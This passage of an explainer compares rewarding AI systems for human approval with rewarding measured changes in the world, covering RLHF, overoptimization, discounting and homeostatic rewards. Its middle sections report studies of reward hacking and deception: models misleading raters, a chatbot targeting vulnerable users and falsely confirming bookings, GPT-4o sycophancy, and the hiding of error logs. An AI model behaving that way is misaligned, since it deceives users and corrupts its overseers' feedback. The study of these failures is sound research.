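# Rewarding AI systems for measured changes in the world instead of human approval

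## What is the difference between rewarding approval and rewarding a measured change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to repeat the kinds of action that brought high reward. The designer chooses where the reward comes from. An approval reward comes from a person's judgement of what the program did, or from a model that predicts such judgements. A measured-change reward is the difference between two measurements of something in the world, such as a test score, a laboratory value or a program's running time.

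A hypothetical tutoring program teaches algebra to a student who scored 40 out of 100 on a standard test before the first lesson. Its designers can reward it either when people rate its lessons highly or when the student's score goes up. The two rewards may produce quite different teaching, even though the designers would describe their aim in the same words either way.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

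The state describes the situation at one moment. For the tutor, it includes the conversation so far and the student's record, though the tutor can only infer what the student actually knows. An action is what the tutor does next, such as explaining something, asking a question or setting an exercise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule. The environment is everything outside the policy, including the student, the test and the script that adds up the marks. It supplies a new state and a reward after each action.

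Teaching often pays off late. A hard exercise today may bring in nothing until an exam next month, so learning algorithms maximise the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, define it, from step t to the final step T, in a way that comes to

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

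The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts today. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 15 points two steps away counts as 0.9² × 15, or about 12 points. Students and the world vary, so no policy guarantees a particular return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to specify in the goal what they want achieved, but not how to achieve it. Rewarding test scores follows this advice easily. Rewarding ratings of a lesson follows it less well, because the rater sees how the lesson was taught and may have opinions about the method.

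### Training from human feedback

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer as to which poem is better, but people can say which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such preferences into a reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in its environment. A person watches two recorded clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks, and the policy trains on the predictions as its reward. The reward model reduces the amount of human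 feedback needed. A policy needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and in these experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

People hand out absolute scores inconsistently, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for asking them to compare two outputs instead. To get numbers back out of the comparisons, Christiano and colleagues assume that the chance of a person's preferring clip A to clip B depends on the gap between their rewards:

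$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward model's total for clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50% if the two clips have equal totals, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3. Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between totals, so the scale has no natural zero. A reward of 4 is therefore not four units of anything, although an output with that reward is more likely to win a comparison than one with a reward of 3.

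Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new answers and was trained on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty that grew as GPT-3 drifted from the version trained by imitation. The penalty guards against answers that the reward model overrates. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

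In this set-up the episode ends when the answer is complete, so the reward arrives before anyone has cooked the recipe or followed the advice. This caused a problem for Ouyang and colleagues, who asked contractors to mark whether answers were potentially harmful but dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used".

### Rewarding the difference between two readings

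A measured-change reward needs no model of anyone's preferences. Write m(s) for the reading in state s. The reward for the step from one state to the next is then

$$r_t = m(s_{t+1}) - m(s_t)$$

If the student's score rises from 40 to 55 after a month of lessons, the tutor's reward is 15. If the score falls to 35, the reward is -5, and if it stays at 40, the reward is zero, however much the raters liked the lessons. The earlier score is the baseline for measuring the change. If the goal is to reduce a quantity, the designer flips the sign.

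Raghu and colleagues built a reward largely of this kind for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Their system learned from the hospital records of 17,898 patients to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, in four-hour steps. The reward uses two readings as proxies for the patient's health: the SOFA score, which sums up organ failure, and the level of lactate, which rises when tissue lacks oxygen. A 2-point fall in the SOFA score adds 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 to the reward. A change in lactate adds or subtracts at most 2, because the formula flattens large changes. The reward also includes terms that are not based on changes. An unchanged SOFA score above zero subtracts 0.025, and at the end of the stay survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. The designers kept the intermediate rewards small so that lab values would not outweigh survival. *medDreamer*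 (2025), a later system for sepsis and mechanical ventilation, also rewards changes in the same two sepsis readings, with weights that clinicians set.

The tutoring program has a real counterpart too. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models as maths tutors, with another language model in the student's seat. Before any dialogue the student model attempts a problem 16 times, and the share of correct attempts becomes the baseline. The tutor then works with it on a similar problem. Afterwards the student model attempts the original problem 16 more times, with its own side of the dialogue in view and the tutor's words hidden. The core of the reward for an improvement is the gain divided by the room there was to gain:

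$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Under this formula, a rise from 40% to 55% gives a reward of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The tutor can't lower the baseline because the first test comes before the dialogue. Here too, the designers supplemented the measurement with a judgment of conduct like one a rater would give. Another language model reads each dialogue, and a penalty replaces the tutor's reward if the tutor said something false or gave away the solution.

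### From the target quantity to the learner

Neither kind of reward reaches directly what the designer cares about, the target quantity. For the tutor this is what the student knows of algebra. An instrument, the test, turns it into a reading, the score. A reward function, often a few lines of code, turns readings into a reward, here by subtracting 40. The learner then changes the policy so as to collect more of that reward:

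target quantity → reading → reward function → learner

An approval reward is produced in the same steps as a reward for measured change, but with different parts. A rater replaces the instrument, a rating replaces the reading, and a reward model replaces the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly describes the reward model as supplying the reward that the environment would otherwise return.

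A measurement can miss part of the target quantity. A score on thirty equations is a proxy, a quantity that the designer rewards in place of the target because it is measurable. A tutor that drills those thirty types of equation raises the score without teaching much algebra. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that software can compute an object's distance from known positions, but that cleanliness needs other evidence, and that the reward doesn't protect conditions nobody measures. Often there is no measurement to begin with. *Echo* (2026) points out that an agent working in an ordinary digital workspace gets no automatic signal on whether its change served the task, so somebody has to build one.

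An AI system being trained can also interfere with the measurement, which is called measurement tampering. For example, if a tutor is rewarded for a student's test score and passes the student answers during the test, the score no longer reflects what the student knows.

The step from reading to reward can fail if the designer gets a weight, a sign or the baseline wrong, or if a reward model mispredicts its raters. A tutor with access to the school's server could also rewrite the script that subtracts the 40. That would be reward-function tampering, as would interfering with the feedback that trains a reward model. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That is true of a chess program, but someone has to ensure it for an agent with access to the system that computes its reward.

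The last link, learning from the score, is difficult when the score arrives a month late, because the tutor has to work out which of several hundred explanations earned it. The tutor can also learn to exploit any gap in the earlier links. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, so it includes drilling students for the test as well as cheating, even though drilling doesn't involve tampering with the test.

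### Judged beforehand, reported afterwards, or recorded

Contrasting "human feedback" with "real outcomes" conflates two questions, who provides the signal and whether the consequences have happened yet. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton offer two terms for the second question, "prejudgement" and "grounded rewards". Prejudgement is an expert's approval of an action before its consequences are known, such as approving a cake recipe on paper. Grounded rewards are "signals that arise from the environment itself", which includes people. A user gives a grounded reward by reporting whether the cake tasted good, how tired exercise left them or how much a headache hurts. Silver and Sutton believe that prejudgement limits what a system can discover, and they sketch a way for users to steer grounded rewards.

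The tutor can therefore get its reward from three sources. A teacher may read the transcript of a lesson and give it four stars out of five before the student has tried anything alone. That rating is human and a prejudgement. The student may report a week later that she managed her homework without help, which is human and grounded. Or her test score may rise from 40 to 55, which is grounded and comes from an instrument. People arguing about whether to trust people or measurements tend to overlook the student's report, because it is both human and grounded. Such a report can even be a measured change. If a patient rates a headache 7 out of 10 in the morning and 4 after taking medicine, the patient has acted as the instrument and measured a 3-point fall in pain.

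In practice, the line between prejudging consequences and reporting them is less clear than the definitions suggest. The people in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments watched the backflip happen, so they saw most of the consequences that mattered. The user also judges outcomes in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where Leike, Krueger and colleagues base their proposal for learned rewards partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. Approval becomes prejudgement mainly when the effects fall outside what the rater sees, as they do with written advice. Even the same star rating can be either a report or a forecast. A student who gives a lesson five stars because she enjoyed it is reporting a consequence, but if she does so because she thinks she learned a lot, she is making a forecast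 that the test may not confirm.

### Checks on an output

Much recent training of language models uses a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of an output, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version of RLHF that replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set held 29,946 prompts, made up of maths problems and instructions whose constraints a program can check. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average over all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

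Rewarding a measured change removes a whole stage of training, along with the cost and subjectivity of collecting preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games as the domains where this works. It names only one remaining way to fail, an output that passes the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This is a large problem. The domains also leave out much of what people ask for. In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 data, classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, and open-ended generation and brainstorming about 57%.

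A verifiable reward need not measure anything outside the computer. The answer key exists before the model answers, and the model can earn its 10 points without anything in the world changing. Such rewards can still count as grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that learned by interacting with a formal proof system.

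A check of this kind can also provide the measurements for a measured-change reward. Macina and colleagues mark each attempt at a problem right or wrong, as with a verifiable reward, but the student, not the tutor, makes the attempts. The tutor's reward depends on the difference between the student's marks before and after the dialogue.

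## What goes wrong when the reward is human approval?

An AI tutor rewarded by ratings learns to give the lessons that its raters like. Raters sometimes misjudge which lessons teach algebra, and the reward model sometimes mispredicts the raters. Without these errors the tutor would learn to teach, but training magnifies them because the tutor learns to repeat any lesson whose reward is too high.

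### Strategies that raters undervalue

Suppose that students learn algebra best when they struggle with an unfamiliar problem for twenty minutes before the tutor explains anything. Raters who find such a lesson unkind or badly organised will mark it down, and a tutor trained on their ratings will stop giving it. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance because an agent can't discover a better strategy if its raters don't appreciate it. They contrast this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play both games. They also imagine training a system on the judgement of experts from 1,000 years ago, who would have approved of theistic explanations of physics that people needed experiments to move past.

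Silver and Sutton support their claim of a ceiling with examples, not a controlled comparison, and how high the ceiling is depends on whether raters judge the method or the result. Raters can only approve methods they understand, but they can approve results they could never achieve themselves, which is why Leike and colleagues expected judging a result to be easier than producing it. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents that never saw the game score sometimes reached superhuman play, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In some cases they did better than agents trained on the game's own reward, because human feedback shaped the reward better than the game's programmers had.

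Raters' power to mark down a strategy is also a safeguard. A teacher who reads a plan in which the student works through the night can reject it before the student loses any sleep, whereas a test score would reflect the damage only afterwards, if at all. But the teacher can also reject good plans they happen to dislike, and a designer can't remove that limit without giving up some of the protection. The safeguard also depends on raters being able to recognise a harmful plan.

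### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike the ones people rated. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes an early case in which people stopped giving feedback too soon. As the agent kept exploring, the reward model overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had rated, so the agent settled on hitting a ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point.

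Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

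They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both, they measured the distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. With d for its square root, the gain in gold score followed

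$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than the model's original ones, however high the reward model scores them. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

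Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the original model, which Ouyang and colleagues had used as a guard, worked much like stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

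The models in those experiments are old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving that model out doesn't cure the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

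$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once K passes about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Taken literally, the formula implies that quality improves very slowly as feedback increases. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model. Even so, in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely tracked the square root of log M. Log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form of the relationship is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly.

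Combining several reward models, or scoring answers pessimistically where the reward model is unsure, reduces the damage, according to earlier work that Aouad and colleagues review. Judging by DeepMind's ball game, it may also help to keep collecting ratings as the policy changes. But these remedies only bring the reward model closer to its raters, who can be wrong.

### Persuasion in place of correctness

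*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each answer, and earned more for correct verdicts.

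Training raised approval in every setting and barely changed how often the answers were correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
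| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance, even though they spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained than before (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, so raters fell back on running tests, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

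Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They checked the code and found that the model had almost no honest way to earn its reward. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to roughly a tenth of that, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences, using a newer language model that could take in the whole passage, and gave the passage to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

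The cuts explain only part of the original result. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts while keeping their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or on details of its prompting. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

Wen and colleagues responded in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Many real raters don't have that time. But their paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice without mentioning either choice, and the size of the effect on the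 reading task is hard to trust.

The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The result is only indirect evidence against rewarding approval, though, because neither a person nor a reward model supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This was in effect a verifiable reward with weak tests, used as a substitute for hurried raters.

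### Manipulating the people who give feedback

Chandna and colleagues agree that the general danger is real, and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it may have a lot of information about its user, so it could learn tricks that work on that particular person.

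Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had already gone through safety training. In one setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, its booking tool failed with an error users couldn't see, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

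Williams and colleagues then changed the simulation so that only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training, because those tests don't include the kind of user it had learned to target.

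The obvious fixes only partly worked. Adding safety examples barely reduced harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but the booking task shows how such a veto can fail. The filter stopped the outright lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model missed this gentler deception.

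The users were all simulated, and their profiles described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people seldom announce this, but the effect persisted when the profiles left it out. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't have to be right about most people, because if even a small minority rewards harmful answers, the model can learn during training to identify those users.

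On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment is that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because several changes were made at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The company's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer right after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

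The episode is only partly evidence against human judgement, because some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company overruled them because its automated evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model. It has since committed to blocking releases over such behavior even when the metrics look good. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

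### Raters who see part of the situation

Even when an AI system isn't exploiting raters' opinions, some raters misjudge its work because they can't see what happened. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to stop between the object and the camera, which raters watching the video mistook for a grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

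Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the problem into mathematics. Their example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages. A silent log may therefore mean that it hid a failed installation or that it never tried, and the rater has to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untouched system is worth 0, an openly failed installation −4 and a hidden failure −5. A rater who sees a one-in-ten chance that silence hides a failure values the silent log at

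$$0.1 \times (-5) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.5$$

Hiding the failure then earns 3.5 more than admitting it, although it is actually worse by 1. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and leads her to overestimate it by more.

The opposite problem arises when a rater takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print long logs that she doesn't want to read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They prove that if what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, and training on her comparisons picks a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive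 inflation, overjustification or both.

White lines worked for the robot because its designers knew what the raters were missing. A more general approach is to build the raters' limited view into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases, and the learner found the best policy in three, while the standard method failed in all four. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see. These tests used a simple simulated rater whose beliefs were known, but real people's beliefs aren't known in advance.

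### Rating a state for what it promises

Even a rater who sees everything and judges it correctly can mislead an AI system that learns from her approval. Suppose she compares two clips of an AI tutor teaching algebra and prefers the one in which the student has just set up the right equation, because a solution will soon follow. If the reward model rewards the setup itself, the tutor may get the most reward by having students repeatedly set up equations and never solve any.

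Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe this as confusing reward with value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself. Its value is the reward that a person expects to follow from it. The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards assumes that people add up only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count what the last state promises:

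$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here r is the reward, V is the value, and s_T is the state in which the clip ends. If people compare single steps in this way and the algorithm ignores V, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant rather than r. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of r and V.

Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. In the smallest example from Marklund and colleagues, an ordinary state is worth 0, a tedious intermediate state is worth −1 and a goal is worth, say, 100. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and waits a long time for its next chance. A full round takes about 100 steps, so pursuing the goal earns about 1 per step. If the learned reward credits the intermediate state with 5, the agent stays there forever to collect 5 per step, while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. They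 prove that any fixed degree of mixture, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough.

Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In good treatment, the patient practices resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep asking for only one minute, particularly since a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward.

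A company would presumably notice such a therapist and correct it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the next version might pursue a different intermediate goal. Their proof covers only the three-state example, however, and they concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. How people express their preferences also matters. Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that if people's choices reflect how far each action falls short of the best one available, the learner can treat that shortfall as its reward without changing the best policy. In their tests, though, rough estimates of the shortfall worked poorly.

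Designers who write rewards by hand often reward intermediate steps too, so the mistake doesn't require human raters. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept collecting reward for as long as it stayed on the top rung. A reward for gaining height would have stopped as soon as the agent stopped climbing.

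## Does it matter whether reward is paid for a change or for a level?

Suppose the top rung of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge is worth 5 and the key beyond it is worth 100 (these numbers are invented). If an agent collects 5 on every step it stays on the rung, then with a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, far more than the key. An agent rewarded for the change gets 5 only once, when it arrives. It loses that 5 when it climbs down but gains 100 for the key, so getting the key is the better choice.

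Rewarding a change instead of a level can change what the agent does. But when the whole reward comes from a single measured quantity, the two often favour exactly the same policy, depending largely on how the learner discounts later rewards.

### Without discounting, only the endpoints count

Take the student who scored 40 before tutoring, and suppose she scores 55, 50 and 70 on three later tests. The changes are +15, −5 and +20, which add up to 30. That is her last score minus her first. The scores in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once:

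$$(m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_T - m_{T-1}) = m_T - m_0$$

Suppose a student starts at 40 and then scores 55, 50 and 70 on three tests. Rewarding the change gives 15 − 5 + 20 = 30, while rewarding the level gives 55 + 50 + 70 = 175. If the student had reached 70 on the first test and stayed there, the levels would add up to 210, but the changes would still add up to 30. Each further test also adds another score to the total of levels, so a tutor rewarded for levels gains by prolonging the course even if the student learns nothing more.

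Rewarding changes is fine when only the final result matters, because gains and losses along the way cancel out. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a program to edit summaries of the shape of data and rewards the improvement from each edit. This gives the program frequent feedback, and the total reward still depends only on the final result. For a patient, what happens along the way matters a great deal, but a night in which blood pressure collapses and recovers earns zero, the same as a quiet night.

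### Discounting brings the levels back

With a discount factor γ below 1, the scores no longer cancel completely. The score m_t counts with weight γ^(t−1) when the student reaches it, and comes off again one step later with the smaller weight γ^t. A share of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) is left over. If the course goes on forever and scores stay within fixed limits, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (m_{t+1} - m_t) = -m_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} m_t$$

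The weights on the later scores add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of all later scores minus the starting score. The tutor can't change the starting score, and 1 − γ is a positive constant. The reward for changes therefore ranks policies exactly as the reward for levels does.

In the example, let γ be 0.9 and let the student stay at 70 after the third test. The changes are worth 15 − 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 20 = 26.7. The levels are worth 667, and 0.1 × 667 − 40 is again 26.7. Reaching 70 at once would now be better, since it is worth 30. The dip from 55 to 50 is still worth accepting if it leads to 70, as it might when the tutor has to undo a bad habit first. The dip subtracts 5 now and the recovery adds 20γ a step later, so accepting the dip gives a higher total whenever γ is above 0.25. A tutor with γ below 0.25 would leave the student at 55.

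The factor 1 − γ leaves the ranking unchanged only when nothing else contributes to the reward. If a designer replaces levels with changes at γ = 0.99 and leaves the other terms alone, the measurement counts for a hundredth of what it did before. This is why the agent on the ladder leaves for the key. The same replacement would alter the balance between lab values and the 15 points for survival in the sepsis system that Raghu and colleagues built.

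The equivalence also holds only if the course never ends. If it stops after T tests, no later change subtracts the last score, which keeps its full weight of γ^(T−1). With three tests and γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. The last score counts as though it would last forever, which rewards cramming. A tutor that produces scores of 40, 40 and 70 earns 24.3 for the changes, while one that lifts the student to 60 immediately and keeps her there earns only 20. Rewarding levels over the same three tests reverses the order, giving about 133 to the tutor that crams and 163 to the steady one. If the 70 would fade within a week, rewarding levels ranks the two tutors correctly.

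### Movement toward a set point

For some quantities, more is not always better. A program that doses insulin and earns reward for every fall in blood glucose keeps earning as the patient goes from normal to dangerously low. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a model of animal motivation that avoids this. Each quantity the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the whole state of the body, H, lies from the set points. The reward for eating or shivering is the fall in drive:

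$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

If the set point for glucose is 5 and D is the absolute difference from it, a fall from 9 to 5 gives a reward of 4, and a further fall to 2 gives a reward of -3.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point. The return equals the initial drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later drives, which is the earlier formula with the sign flipped. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the proof to continuous time. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a general method for goals that depend on an accumulated stock, such as food eaten.

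The proof fails without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin explain why with the example of a walker who has an hour to get from one fixed point on a hill to another, where height stands for drive. If each descent earns as much reward as the same climb loses, regardless of when it happens, a detour over the summit doesn't change the total. With discounting, the best plan is to go down at once, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb to the finish at the end. They suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards, though that is hard to test. For a designer, the consequence is that an undiscounted reward for changes gives a medical program no reason to keep a patient stable along the way.

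The model can also explain why animals sometimes deliberately move away from a set point. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a warning cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared, and when the cue came without an injection, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents in Keramati and Gutkin's model learned the same response, because warming up before the injection makes the later drop below the set point smaller.

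*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a harder problem, in which a simulated four-legged animal had to control eight joints and keep two nutrients in balance. Its reward was 100 times the fall in its squared distance from the nutritional set point, minus small penalties for tilting and effort. The animal learned to walk to food and to trade one nutrient off against the other in patterns that biologists have recorded in real animals.

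Adding a small reward that doesn't depend on the change in drive can distort behavior. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin gave very tasty food a fixed bonus T per meal, whether or not the animal needed the meal. The simulated animal then settled above its set point. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and each meal adds K to the body's stores, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K).

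Knowledge of algebra has no set point, since nobody can know too much of it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes a variant that counts only shortfalls, for such cases. Keramati and Gutkin also concede that their model doesn't cover rewards such as novelty or companionship, for which the body has no known set point.

### A difference that gives no incentive

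A designer might discount the new score before subtracting the old one and reward γm(s′) − m(s), where s′ is the state after s. It looks like a more careful version of the plain change, but it removes the incentive altogether. Each score now comes in with weight γ^t and goes out with weight γ^t, so the cancellation is exact:

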